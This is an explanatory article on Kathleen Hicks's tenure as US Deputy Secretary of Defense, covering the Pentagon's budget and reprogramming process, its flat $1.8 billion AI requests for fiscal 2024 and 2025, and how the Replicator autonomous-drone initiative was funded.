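# Kathleen Hicks on Pentagon AI budgets and funding for autonomous systems

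## Kathleen Hicks's job and how the Pentagon gets its money

Kathleen Hicks was US Deputy Secretary of Defense, the second-ranking official in the Pentagon, from February 2021 to January 2025. In budget matters she is best known for presenting the department's requests for artificial intelligence (AI) money and for Replicator, an August 2023 initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Both depended on Congress, which grants defense money year by year and for stated purposes. She spent much of her tenure arguing with lawmakers about how freely the Pentagon could use that money.

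Her background was in strategy. The Department of Defense's *Kathleen H. Hicks*, an official biography, lists senior planning and policy posts from 2009, then eight years at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The deputy's job, though, is largely to manage the department and its money. Macaulay (2021), in *Who's Who in Defense*, described it as overseeing daily operations, including the budget, and a Department of Defense directive makes the deputy the chief operating officer. The deputy also manages the department's entire budgeting process and can call the services and agencies into the Deputy's Management Action Group to settle budget disputes.

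Hicks also presented the finished budget requests to the press. She opened the briefings on the fiscal year (FY) 2024 request on 13 March 2023 and on the FY2025 request on 11 March 2024, both times alongside Admiral Christopher Grady, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The FY2022 request, the first of her tenure, came out later in the year, on 28 May 2021, and the Department of Defense's *FY2022 OUSDC Budget Rollout briefing* (2021) lists two other officials as presenters.

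The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), established in 2022, is the Pentagon's central office for data and AI. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) buys and adapts commercial technology for the military, and its director has reported directly to the Secretary of Defense since 2023. DIU coordinated Replicator under the Deputy's Innovation Steering Group, which Hicks and Grady chaired together. *Move Fast and Scale*, which Hicks and her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman published in June 2026, gives the fullest description of that arrangement. The military services kept control of their own programs, while DIU brought together the testers, budget officials and others whose approval those programs needed.

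### From plan to request

The Pentagon still builds its budget with a system that Secretary Robert McNamara introduced in 1961. It has four phases: planning, programming, budgeting and execution. *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)* (2022), by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, gives FY2022 as an example. Planning for that year's request began in early 2019, and the fiscal year opened in October 2021.

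In the planning phase, the under secretary for policy turns the national strategy documents into guidance on what the forces should invest in and give up. Each service and agency then writes a five-year funding plan, and the Pentagon's in-house analysis office, Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, reviews the plans. The first year of each plan becomes a detailed budget estimate. The comptroller, the department's chief financial officer, checks the estimates and normally sends the result to the White House budget office in December. The president's request usually reaches Congress in February.

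A program of record has its own approved place in this budget and multi-year plan. It has a named budget line, officials responsible for it, and funding planned for later years. A prototype may have none of these, even if it works well.

The Pentagon is always working on several budgets at once. In June 2022, officials were spending FY2022 money, watching Congress work on FY2023, assembling FY2024 and planning FY2025. An idea proposed in the spring is therefore too late for two budgets, the one being spent and the one before Congress, unless somebody reopens one of them.

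### What Congress decides

The budget request has no legal force. Congress acts on it through two pairs of committees. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees write the annual defense authorization act, which sets policy and approves programs. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees, through their defense subcommittees, write the appropriations act, which provides the money, so a program that is authorized but receives no appropriation has nothing to spend.

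Appropriators divide the money into separate accounts, chiefly for military personnel, operation and maintenance, procurement, and research and development. Most accounts break down further into lines for particular programs. FY2023 funds for pay and operations were available for one year, research funds for two, and most procurement funds for three. The developers of a new drone test it with research money, but a production run requires procurement money, and repairs require operation and maintenance money. Officials call these categories "colors" of money, and they call the rare funds that they can use for all three purposes "colorless money".

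Congress also has a separate rule for a "new start", a program it has never funded. The Pentagon cannot begin one by taking money from something else without telling Congress.

When Congress has not passed its appropriations by 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that holds spending near the previous year's levels and generally bars new starts. The Pentagon now normally begins its fiscal year under one, and did so every year from FY2010 to FY2018, though not in FY2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Spending Under an Interim Continuing Resolution* (2019). It spent nearly five of the fifteen years to FY2024 under continuing resolutions, according to slides in the Department of Defense's *FY2025 Budget Request*. When Hicks presented the FY2025 request in March 2024, more than five months into FY2024, Congress had still not passed that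 year's budget, MeriTalk reported in *Hicks FY2024 Budget Delay Devastating to National Security*.

It is less clear how much damage stopgap funding does. CSIS's *What a Continuing Resolution Could Mean for Defense Funding in FY 2025* notes that the services can neither fund new starts nor raise production rates under a stopgap, and that late appropriations leave them little time to negotiate contracts. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), heard similar complaints from officials about FY2017 to FY2020, yet the programs it reviewed avoided delays and cost increases in those years. But its sample included major acquisition programs, which tend to have existing budget lines, so the finding is less reassuring for a new system that doesn't have one yet.

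### Moving money after the law has passed

Congress leaves the department some room to adjust. Strictly, a "transfer" moves money between accounts and a "reprogramming" moves it within one, but the Pentagon calls both reprogramming. A move that needs approval goes like this:

1. After the appropriations act becomes law, the comptroller sends Congress a baseline report that sets out the budget line by line. Until the report arrives, the department may not transfer anything except in a certified emergency.
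2. Officials look for money that its original owners will not spend. Recruiting may have fallen short, exchange rates may have moved in the department's favor, or a service may have canceled a program. By law a transfer must serve a higher priority that arose from an unforeseen military need, and it cannot go to an item for which Congress has already denied funds.
3. The comptroller files a request that explains each increase. Requests usually go in monthly, and one large "omnibus" request is due before 30 June.
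4. The chair and the senior minority member of each of the four committees consider it, eight lawmakers in all. They can approve an item, refuse it or change the amount.
5. The comptroller moves the money. For FY2024 the law capped general transfers at $6 billion.

The fourth step rests more on custom than on law. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) reports that the department does not regard prior approval as legally binding, and that the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *INS v. Chadha* may limit Congress's power to make it binding. The department normally waits for the committees' answer anyway, because they will write its next budget.

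Smaller moves within an account can skip the committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) traces the limits above which approval becomes necessary:

| Account | FY2003 | FY2020 | FY2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel | $10 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| Operation and maintenance | $15 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| Procurement | $20 million | $10 million or 20% of the line | $15 million or 20% of the line |
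| Research and development | $10 million | $10 million or 20% of the line | $15 million or 20% of the line |

Where the table gives two figures, the lower one applies, so in FY2024 officials could move only $6 million on a $30 million procurement line without asking for approval. The procurement limit rose that year but was still below its 2003 level, even without adjusting for inflation.

The Department of Defense cannot use any of this leeway for a new start. According to its July 2024 guide, *Budget Execution Flexibilities and the Reprogramming Process*, it may announce a small new start by letter and go ahead if no committee objects within 30 days. A new start counts as small if the whole effort costs less than $20 million in procurement or less than $10 million in research. Anything larger goes to the eight lawmakers.

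Congressional committees do approve large reprogramming requests. In the summer of 2023 the comptroller asked for $3.89 billion of increases in the Department of Defense's *Omnibus 2023*, and the marked-up version came to $3.39 billion. The Navy wanted another $513 million for the MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker aircraft whose development had fallen behind schedule. Senate appropriators deferred $52 million of that, and the remaining $461 million nearly tripled the budget line for the year. The package also contained a new start, a $14.5 million first installment on upgrades to four landing ships, with money from another ship modernization line. Reprogramming worked best here for a program that Congress already knew, and much of the package went to pay, food and repairs.

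### A drone in the valley of death

In this invented example, a small company builds an attritable drone, meaning one cheap enough for commanders to accept losing. The prototype passes its last military test in April 2023, and the service that sponsored the test wants to buy a first production run for $40 million.

The FY2023 budget is already law and has no line for the drone, and the FY2024 request went to Congress a month before the test. The next budget still open inside the Pentagon is FY2025, so over the summer the service adds the drone to its five-year plan at the expense of something else. The drone gets through the reviews and appears in the president's request in March 2024. Fiscal 2025 begins that October, eighteen months after the test, but Congress has passed only a continuing resolution. Because the drone is a new start, the service cannot sign a production contract. A full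 appropriation follows in March 2025, and only then can the contract talks lead to an order. By then the company has spent 23 months paying its engineers and keeping its suppliers interested without an order, relying on a line in the service's plan.

This is the "valley of death", the gap in which a working technology fails for lack of money or a buyer before it reaches the next stage. The budget calendar delayed the drone in the story, even though no official turned it down.

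The service could have tried to reprogram funds. The $40 million production run is too large to handle by letter, so the service would have needed someone in the department willing to give up the money and the consent of all four committees. If the request had missed the June 2023 omnibus, that autumn's continuing resolution would probably have blocked it until the following spring. Faster routes exist for emergencies. The July 2024 guide lists an authority to spend up to $200 million a year on urgent equipment for a current or expected operation, but a promising drone that wasn't needed for such an operation would not qualify.

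The real FY2025 was harsher than the invented one in one respect, because Congress never passed a regular defense appropriation for that year and settled on a full-year continuing act. A later Department of Defense memo explains that, under that act, the Pentagon could begin a new start only if the House-passed bill or the Senate committee's bill for the year had provided for it. The invented drone would have needed to be in at least one of those bills.

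Critics have long blamed the budget process. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, complained in 2019 of lead times of two years or more. Defenders, whose case the Congressional Research Service also sets out, reply that the department can amend its request, ask for a supplemental appropriation or reprogram funds without a new system. But each option requires a senior official to put in time and call in favors, which officials will seldom do for a $40 million drone.

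Hicks and Sherman describe several valleys, or gaps, that a new system must cross: between basic research and advanced development, between a prototype and a program of record, and between an established program and production in useful numbers. They concede that some failure is healthy, because the military should not buy every clever idea, but they complain that good systems fail too and that established contractors have an unfair advantage over newcomers. They rank the passage from prototype to large-scale production as the worst valley, and Hicks chose to address it with Replicator.

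Hicks announced the Replicator initiative in late August 2023. Congress had already had the FY2024 request for five months, and FY2025 money was more than a year away at best. Replicator's first-year funding therefore had to come from budgets that officials had drawn up before it existed.

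## The AI budget requests for fiscal 2024 and 2025

The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI for fiscal 2024 and the same amount for fiscal 2025. Hicks argued at the first briefing that the budget would help deter China, but she said little about AI in particular at either briefing, and her colleagues had trouble explaining what the $1.8 billion would buy.

Most of the sums below come from two sets of slides by the Department of Defense's comptroller, *Fiscal Year 2024 Budget Request* (2023) and its FY2025 successor. The FY2025 total comes from *DOD's 2025 Budget Request Provides 4.5% Raise for Service Members*, an article by Garamone and Lopez for the department's news service.

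| Requested | FY2024 | FY2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Joint command and control | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
| All research and development | $145.0 billion | $143.2 billion |
| Department of Defense total | $842.0 billion | $849.8 billion |

The second row is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a plan to connect sensors, weapons and headquarters across all the services. By the FY2025 request, the Pentagon had renamed it Combined JADC2 (CJADC2). The plan consists of several projects. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon requesting more than $3B for AI, JADC2* lists Project Convergence in the Army, Project Overmatch in the Navy and Marine Corps, and the Advanced Battle Management System in the Air and Space Forces. These networks use AI to sort data, so adding the first two rows together could count some money twice.

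### What Hicks told reporters

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Leaders* reported that on 13 March 2023 Hicks called the FY2024 request "first and foremost" a procurement budget. She wanted weapons that would arrive soon as well as in later years. C4ISRNET, a defense technology outlet, listed AI among several "key technology areas", and Edwards (2023) also listed directed energy and quantum sensors. C4ISRNET reported that she highlighted the $1.8 billion, but did not quote her stating the figure.

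Hicks described munitions, platforms and forces as the visible parts of a "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. She said the department was also paying for the less visible systems that link them, including JADC2, which she promised would "deliver proven enhancements to the warfighter in the next four years".

The budget documents describe the AI money as funding for "responsible AI/ML-enabled capabilities on secure and reliable platforms" (ML is machine learning), workforce development and department-wide data management. The FY2025 slides repeat the description word for word.

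At the second briefing, on 11 March 2024, Hicks listed AI among the areas in which the department was still investing despite that year's spending cap, along with basic research, advanced technology, experimentation, and cyber and space capabilities. She also promised "robust procurement" and strong market signals to industry, according to ExecutiveGov. The $1.8 billion figure appeared in the documents published that day.

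The Pentagon requested $874 million for AI in FY2022 and gave no dollar figure for AI in its FY2023 request, according to Elkind (2023), in *Pentagon's $1.8 billion AI request keeps US in 'race to achieve superiority'*. The $1.8 billion request for FY2024 was slightly more than double the FY2022 figure. But it also covers data management and training, and if the FY2022 figure left those out, some of the increase came from counting more items. Without an FY2023 figure, the two requests are also weak evidence of a trend.

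### Why the AI request stayed flat

The official explanation is the Fiscal Responsibility Act, which President Biden signed in June 2023 after Republicans in Congress refused to raise the limit on federal borrowing without spending restraint. The Act suspended the limit and capped discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year. Spending above the caps would trigger automatic cuts, known as sequestration.

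Chairman Mike Rogers said in a statement from the House Armed Services Committee (2024) that the FY2025 cap on national defense was $895 billion. That total exceeds the Pentagon's $849.8 billion because it includes nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy and some smaller activities. The FY2024 request also had separate totals for national defense ($886.3 billion) and the department ($842.0 billion), which press reports sometimes mix up.

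DefenseScoop's *Why the Pentagon didn't request higher funding for AI in fiscal 2025* quoted Hicks at length on how the department had chosen what to fund within the cap. She said it had put near-term readiness and people first. A Pentagon spokesperson added that the reductions fell on programs that would deliver nothing to the force until the 2030s. But Hicks said "we must grow the defense budget in the out-years", the later years of the five-year plan, because China was modernizing so quickly.

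However, the cap applied to defense as a whole, and AI was about 0.2% of the department's request. The department could have found another $100 million for AI by trimming something else. It did find more money for other priorities, and its request for cyberspace activities, for example, rose from $13.5 billion to $14.5 billion. The cap limited overall growth, but AI got none of that growth because the department ranked other priorities higher.

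The AI request still fared better than much of the research budget. The overall research request fell by 1.2%, and the science and technology portion fell by 3.4%, from $17.8 billion to $17.2 billion. The request for the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, a fund for trying out new technology, dropped by about a third. Officials told DefenseScoop that the flat AI figure did not reflect a change in priority, and these comparisons mostly support that claim.

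The department requested $1.8 billion for AI in FY2025, the same as the year before. Garamone and Lopez put inflation at about 3%, which makes the flat request a real cut of roughly 3%. Matching the previous year's buying power would have taken $1.854 billion, about $54 million more than the department requested. The request for the whole department rose by 0.9% in cash but fell by about 2% in real terms. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon budget woes* reported that Comptroller Mike McCord conceded the increase was below inflation and the Pentagon had no real growth. The year before, according to Inside Defense, senior officials had claimed real growth of just under 1%.

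The AI figure is imprecise, though, because the slides round to the nearest $100 million. Each year's request could have been anywhere from $1.75 billion to $1.85 billion, so the request could have fallen or risen by almost $100 million between the two years. A large enough increase would have kept pace with inflation. A 3% real cut is the best estimate from the published numbers, but the rounding error could be larger than the cut.

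In March 2024, Congress still had not enacted an FY2024 budget figure, so "flat" meant that the FY2025 request matched the FY2024 request, neither of which had been funded.

### What "$1.8 billion for AI" measures

DefenseScoop asked officials in March 2024 which programs made up the $1.8 billion, but they could not immediately list or confirm them all. McCord told reporters the same day that the number did not necessarily reflect AI's impact because AI was "in so many places". C4ISRNET (2024) reported that he promised an accurate inventory as soon as possible.

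His explanation is plausible. The Pentagon budgets by program, and AI is often just one part of a program that mainly produces something else, such as a radar or an intelligence system. GAO counted at least 685 AI projects at the department in 2021, including some tied to major weapons. Two careful analysts could disagree about how much of each program counts as AI and reach quite different totals. Still, an office that publishes a total should be able to produce the list behind it, and the department had published the same total a year earlier.

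For *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* (2024), analysts at the market-research firm Deltek instead searched the research and procurement budget books for keywords and added up the programs they found. The total was $20.9 billion, more than eleven times the official figure, including $19.8 billion for research.

Both totals can be right because Deltek counted the entire budget of any program that used AI in whole or in part. Suppose the Air Force asks for $300 million to upgrade a radar, including $6 million for software that learns to recognize targets. Deltek's method adds the full $300 million to the total. A count of the AI work alone adds $6 million, and a count limited to programs mainly about AI adds nothing. Deltek warned contractors that its sums were not the full AI budget of any part of the department. If all of the official $1.8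 billion falls within the research programs Deltek found, AI accounts for about 9% of their combined budget.

The keyword method also produces odd trends. Deltek's total for FY2025 was $25 million above FY2024 but $2.4 billion below what Congress enacted for FY2023, even though the number of AI-related programs had gone up. A few large drops drove the decline, including one in an Army program for integrating missile defense systems, which spent $117.7 million in FY2023 and had a request of only $13.0 million for FY2025. Readers cannot tell from those totals how much of the lost $105 million had paid for AI. Comparing a past year's enacted budget with a new request also tends to exaggerate cuts, because Congress often adds money, as it did in FY2023 when it added $17.7 billion to procurement alone.

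Secrecy limits outside counts of AI spending because a keyword search cannot find AI in a program whose description is classified. Classified programs made up $35.1 billion of the FY2025 research request, almost a quarter of the total.

The $1.8 billion is best read as the comptroller's estimate of spending that the department chose to label as AI. Congress funds the underlying programs line by line rather than voting on the total, so it could cut several AI projects without the cuts appearing in a line called "AI".

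### The Chief Digital and AI Office's share

CDAO does have budget lines of its own. The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2024), the official list of research requests, contains these:

| Research line | FY2023 actual | FY2024 request | FY2025 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO demonstration and validation | $274.9 million | $615.2 million | $371.8 million |
| CDAO military intelligence program | $70.8 million | $34.4 million | none |
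| Alpha-1 development | none | none | $53.3 million |

Alpha-1 is a set of shared services for developing AI. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)*, a page on a commercial budget database, describes it as part of CDAO's work. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* lists a separate management line with a request of $17.2 million for FY2024. The R-1 covers only research accounts, so it omits anything CDAO paid for from operation and maintenance.

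The $615.2 million that HigherGov labels "enacted" for FY2024 was a request, according to a note on every page of the R-1's FY2024 figures. Only the table's FY2023 column shows money the office received.

The office's research request probably stayed about level in FY2025, as the AI total did, although the table shows it falling by about a third, from $649.6 million to $425.1 million. The R-1 has a separate line of $222.9 million for JADC2 development and experimentation, apparently new for FY2025, which brings that year's sum to $648.1 million. The department probably moved CDAO's command-and-control work into that line, though the match could be a coincidence.

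Trade sites give different figures for CDAO's FY2025 budget because each figure covers only part of it. HigherGov's $371.8 million is the whole demonstration and validation line. Martin (2026), in *Breaking Down the DOD's Chief Digital & AI Office Budget for FY25*, gives $139.9 million as the sum dedicated to the office. But the work Martin describes, including AI testing, reference designs for AI systems and tools for responsible AI, closely matches AI/ML Scaffolding, one project within the demonstration and validation line. If that match is right, $139.9 million went to the scaffolding project and the remaining $231.9 million to the line's other work, such as the Advana data platform and training for the digital workforce.

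Most of the $1.8 billion is outside CDAO. The office's identifiable research requests for FY2025 total about $650 million, including the JADC2 line. The Army had three research lines with AI in their titles, totaling $48.9 million. If the official total includes all of these, about $1.1 billion is elsewhere in the department, which fits McCord's account.

### China, and the objection to hurrying

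Hicks wanted to buy new technology to deter China. According to the Department of Defense's report of the 2023 briefing, *Lethal, Resilient, Agile Joint Force Basis for Defense Budget Request*, she measured success by whether Chinese leaders woke up each day, considered the risks of aggression and concluded that "today is not the day". The budget was meant to have the same effect in 2027, 2035 and 2049.

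She made the link to autonomy more directly that August, in the speech that introduced Replicator. She argued that China's great advantage was mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people. The United States could not quickly match that with large crewed ships and aircraft, which take years to build. Autonomous systems could add numbers at lower cost and put fewer people in danger, and engineers could update them faster.

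This is a good argument for cheap drones but a weaker one for the whole $1.8 billion, some of which paid for data management and staff training. Those may well make the military more effective, but they do not offset Chinese missiles the way another thousand drones might. The argument applies better to JADC2, because having many scattered systems is of little use if they cannot share targeting data.

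When Republican lawmakers complained in March 2023 that an $842 billion defense budget was too small, Hicks replied that "comparing who spends what on what" would not itself determine success in combat, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Kathleen Hicks Defends White House's $842B Pentagon Budget*. She pointed to Russia, which had performed badly in Ukraine despite its size. The same caution applies to AI spending. Elkind quoted an industry executive, Parham Eftekhari, who compared the American request with a reported $1.6 billion of Chinese military AI spending and admitted that nobody had verified the Chinese estimates. The comparison can't show who is ahead because so little is known about what either number includes.

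Some in Congress still wanted more AI funding. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who helps lead the Senate AI Caucus, told Elkind that it should grow faster than inflation, given the urgency. Funding in the FY2025 request, at least as published, did not grow that fast.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group in Washington, warned in 2024 that the Pentagon was rushing toward AI weapons without having dealt with their dangers. It feared that machines might make lethal decisions without meaningful human control, and that an American push could encourage rivals to build the same weapons. On this view, China's buildup is a reason to negotiate limits before both sides have large arsenals to protect.

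The Pentagon answered that it could move quickly and still be careful. It had updated its policy on autonomous weapons in early 2023, and CDAO's planned work included testing AI systems for bias and for resistance to attack. These precautions do less to address Public Citizen's worry about an arms race, because a well-tested American weapon can still prompt China to build one. The disagreement is largely about whether China would hold back if the United States did. Hicks's argument depends on China not holding back, and the two budget requests provide no evidence on whether it would.

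## How Replicator was paid for

The first round of Replicator was to cost about $1 billion over two years, half in FY2024 and half in FY2025. The Pentagon got most of the FY2024 money by shifting funds that Congress had already approved for other purposes. It requested the second half in its FY2025 budget, but Congress funded that year through a full-year continuing resolution.

### The promise and the private estimate

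On 6 September 2023, nine days after announcing Replicator, Hicks told a conference in Arlington, Virginia, that "we will not be asking for new money" in FY2024. The initiative would use existing funds, budget lines and legal authorities, according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023).

Hicks and Sherman write that before the launch, Hicks's team estimated that the first year would cost about $500 million, which it expected to find in existing budget lines or by reprogramming FY2023 and FY2024 funds. The team was confident of fitting another $500 million into the FY2025 request, which the Pentagon was still drafting. The promise therefore applied only to the first year, and the team kept both sums private for six months.

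Reporters spent that autumn asking what Replicator would cost. At a round table on 21 November, Hicks answered that "the money is in the programs". She said the services already had budgets for cheap autonomous systems, and Replicator would speed up the most useful ones. She expected each system to cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, not millions, and gave only an upper limit for the total.

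Hicks and Sherman now quote that ceiling as "about 0.5 percent of the Defense budget". But the transcript in the Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Media Round Table* has "something like less than 0.5 percent", and a second transcript from the Defense Writers Group (2023), which hosted the event, matches it. Without "less than", the quote implies about $4.2 billion of that year's $842 billion request, more than eight times the team's private estimate. The real share was 0.059%, or $500 million divided by a budget of about $850 billion, which is the figure Hicks used in a speech in August 2024.

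Her November remark was therefore true, but nobody could have worked out the cost from it. When a reporter asked whether the 0.5% referred to Replicator, she replied "less than 5 percent probably in this space in general", which was probably a slip. She added that Replicator wasn't a budget line, and that the department could total up, mostly in retrospect, the systems it had advanced.

### Finding the first $500 million

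For FY2024, the department planned to draw first on the budget lines of the chosen systems and to reprogram money where those fell short. The plan assumed Congress would pass something close to the appropriations its committees had already approved. By December 2023, when Hicks approved the first group of systems, Congress had passed only stopgap laws, so the department turned to unspent FY2023 money instead.

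The Pentagon sent Congress a classified reprogramming request in early 2024. It later dated the request to January, while press reports put it in early February. A Bloomberg story in Stars and Stripes said the $300 million requested would come from FY2023 programs. It named as a likely beneficiary the Switchblade 600, a 50-pound drone that can circle for 40 minutes before diving onto its target. According to Hicks and Sherman, the request would pay for most of the first group from "clean sources", the Pentagon's term for less important accounts with money to spare because of slow spending.

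This fits poorly with what Hicks told reporters in November. If the money had been in the programs, the department would not have needed to take $300 million, 60% of the year's cost, from other programs. The late budget explains part of the change, since a normal FY2024 appropriation might have given the chosen systems more money of their own. But her answer left out the reprogramming her team had considered from the start.

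Hicks and Sherman write that, instead of waiting for all four committees to consent, Senate appropriators rescinded (cancelled) the money on the department's list of sources and appropriated it again for Replicator in the FY2024 defense act. The act became law on 23 March 2024.

Suppose an Army radio program had $20 million of FY2023 money it could not use. In a reprogramming, the comptroller would have moved that money to a drone program once the committees agreed. Under the act, Congress instead cancelled the radio money and gave the drone program $20 million of FY2024 money. The drone program received the same amount either way and total spending did not rise, but the FY2024 money would normally be available for a year longer.

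The act's rescissions cancelled $2.6 billion in funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 Defense Appropriations* (2025), but neither Congress nor the Pentagon has published which of them paid for Replicator.

### Two different $200 millions

Hicks publicly gave the two-year total of about $1 billion at the FY2025 budget briefing on 11 March 2024. She now wanted about $500 million for each year, and the first year was almost half over. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Plans To Spend $1 Billion On Replicator Over Next Two Years* (2024) reported the total the same day.

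On 20 March, the day before Congress released the text of the act, Hicks said that either an appropriation or a reprogramming could fund Replicator. "We need one of those two pathways to move forward," she said, according to C4ISRNET. *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Ms. Granger* (2024), the official explanation of the act printed in the Congressional Record, then put the money for Replicator at "more than $200,000,000".

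Reporters added this to the $300 million request. In *DOD corrects Replicator inaccuracy, providing rare glimpse into budget decision process*, DiNardo (2024) treated the two as separate sums that together made up the $500 million. But in May, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon secures $500M for first tranche of Replicator systems*, the Pentagon said that the act had provided about $300 million and that this "fully satisfied" the reprogramming request.

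| Source of FY2024 money | As DiNardo understood it in March | As the Pentagon described it in May |
|---|---|---|
| The March 2024 act | $200 million | about $300 million |
| The classified reprogramming request | $300 million | no further money, because the act had met it |
| Other existing funds | none | about $200 million |
| Total | $500 million | about $500 million |

Hicks and Sherman explain that the low figure in the act's statement was deliberate. Publishing the budget lines would have shown China which kinds of systems the Pentagon was buying first, so the department and Congress agreed to acknowledge only a rough total, smaller than the real one. The wording, "more than $200 million", was literally true because the real total was $300 million. But it is hard to see what the understatement protected, since the Pentagon published the higher figure six weeks later without naming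 the lines.

The other $200 million or so is less well documented. Officials told DefenseScoop that some would be reprogrammed from accounts that were spending slowly. They also pointed to other parts of the FY2024 appropriation and to the national security supplemental, an emergency spending law Congress had just passed. They called the funding "fully identified" but were still completing the formalities, and they did not give an amount for each source.

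C4ISRNET warned that the department would have only six months to spend the money from the March act. Research and procurement funds can normally be spent over a longer period, so Replicator's 24-month deadline was the tighter constraint. Seven of those months had passed before the act became law.

### The second year's money

Hicks also kept the FY2025 funding undisclosed, but part of it briefly became public. DIU's budget entry, released on 11 March 2024, showed $67 million moving from DIU to the military services to pay for Replicator systems. The transfer would have cut DIU's planned FY2025 budget from $176.3 million to $109.6 million.

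The Pentagon deleted the passage. Officials told DiNardo that the starting figure was wrong because DIU had entered the budget it had argued for internally. The correct figure was $95.2 million, so the $109.6 million request, if it stood, would raise DIU's budget by about $14 million. The officials blamed the error on a "very skeleton" staff at DIU. But one of them said that whether DIU would have received more without Replicator was an internal matter that did not belong in a public document. The correction rules out the $67 million figure, but DIU may still have received less because of Replicator.

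The Pentagon operated under short stopgap laws from October 2024 to mid-March 2025, half of the eleven months left before Replicator's deadline. Hicks and Sherman write that the full-year resolution that followed would have left a funding gap if Congress had not stepped in later that year.

They may overstate the gap. According to the Congressional Research Service, the full-year law gave the Pentagon $167.5 billion for procurement, slightly more than it had requested, and let it transfer up to $8 billion between accounts. The law set no amounts for individual programs. Its exception for new starts also applied to higher production rates, so the department could probably have paid for much of Replicator from March onward, provided the House or Senate bill covered it. Because the Replicator budget lines are secret, outsiders can't tell how much it paid.

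Hicks and Sherman attribute the rescue to a $500 million line in the budget reconciliation act of July 2025, a spending and tax law that the Senate could pass by simple majority. The line was for "preventing delays in delivery of attritable autonomous military capabilities" and for speeding up such systems. They reasonably infer that it covered Replicator's first round, because the sum and the purpose match. But President Trump signed the act on 4 July, eight weeks before the end-of-August deadline, which was too late for the money to buy many drones that could arrive in time.

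### Whether "no new money" held

Taken literally, Hicks's promise that the Pentagon would not ask for new money in FY2024 mostly held, because it asked to move existing money. The act's $300 million was formally a new appropriation, but cancelled funds paid for it. It is unclear whether any of the other $200 million came from the supplemental. If it did, Replicator used new money, although the administration had sought that law mainly for other purposes, such as helping Ukraine and Israel.

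The promise never covered FY2025, and Hicks had told reporters in November 2023 that the department would add funds in FY2025 where necessary. The $500 million request was new money for Replicator, although it had to fit under the overall cap on defense spending. The reconciliation funding was new money by any definition, but Congress passed it after she had left office.

Replicator still had a cost under "no new money," because most of its first $500 million came from other programs. The published total of $1 billion may also be incomplete. For the second group of systems, which Hicks approved in summer 2024, she required the service or command that proposed each system to find the money for it, except for shared software. Hicks and Sherman do not say whether the $1 billion includes those contributions.

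### The fear for munitions

Munitions budgets were an obvious source of money for Replicator. Representative Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on military technology, had seen the Pentagon take money from them before. Hicks and Sherman recall that he warned it at a hearing on 19 October 2023 not to take money from weapons such as the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile. Gallagher supported Replicator's aim and wanted more weapons in the Pacific soon, but buying fewer long-range missiles to pay for short-range drones might have left American forces there weaker.

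William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made the same point in testimony printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Can It Work?* (2024). He thought thousands of cheap drones could change a war, but supported buying them only if that did not crowd out munitions and other urgent needs.

Hicks responded at the November round table that she had spoken to Gallagher and that the department would not "go after" long-range strike systems or critical munitions, because Replicator was meant to complement them. She also said Replicator was "not a lot of money".

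The public evidence fits her assurance. The March 2024 act authorized multi-year contracts for six munitions, including the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, so Congress was not winding that missile down. After a classified briefing, Gallagher told Politico in December that Replicator was "moving in the right direction", but the department had not yet sent Congress its list of funding sources. That list is still classified, so only people who have seen it can confirm that no important munition lost money.

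### Secrecy about the cost

Gallagher also complained at the hearing that, two months after the announcement, Congress, industry and the public were still "without any details". In March 2024, a Senate aide told C4ISRNET that officials had named specific systems in a briefing for the first time that month, and that "we need to get more into the details". The statement accompanying the March act ordered Hicks to brief appropriators within 60 days on the cost of each system through FY2029 and how the military would use it.

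Hicks made the decisions about disclosure herself. She and Sherman argue that China steals information about new American weapons, and that publishing details would have helped it prepare. That is a good reason to hide which drones the Pentagon was buying and how many, but a much weaker reason to hide the total spending, which reveals little about either. Small companies needed the spending figure because their investors wanted to know how large the market would be. DIU, which dealt with those companies, wanted to announce more systems than Hicks allowed.

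The Pentagon also said little about Replicator for reasons unrelated to China. Air Force Times' *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* reported that Hicks announced the initiative without a full plan for discussing it publicly, and that her staff was not entirely sure how it would work. In late 2023, the department did not know where all the money would come from. One possible source was a DIU fund that the House had proposed, and Hicks kept quiet about it partly because she feared that Senate appropriators would resist.

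Hicks and Sherman now concede that disclosing the overall sum and funding strategy earlier might have eased or prevented some of the criticism. That seems right, at least about the sum. Hicks could have said in September 2023 that the first year would cost roughly $500 million and that the department was still looking for the money. Gallagher would still have asked which programs would lose funding, but he would have known how much money was involved.

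### What the money delivered

The first Replicator systems reached troops in May 2024. By January 2025 the Pentagon planned to deliver 2,500 to 3,000 systems, more than half of them Switchblade 600s, Air Force Times reported. Spread over that many systems, $1 billion is $333,000 to $400,000 each, which is within the range Hicks had given, although some of the money also went to software and testing. Senior officials said the program was on schedule, as did Hicks that month in her last major speech as deputy secretary.

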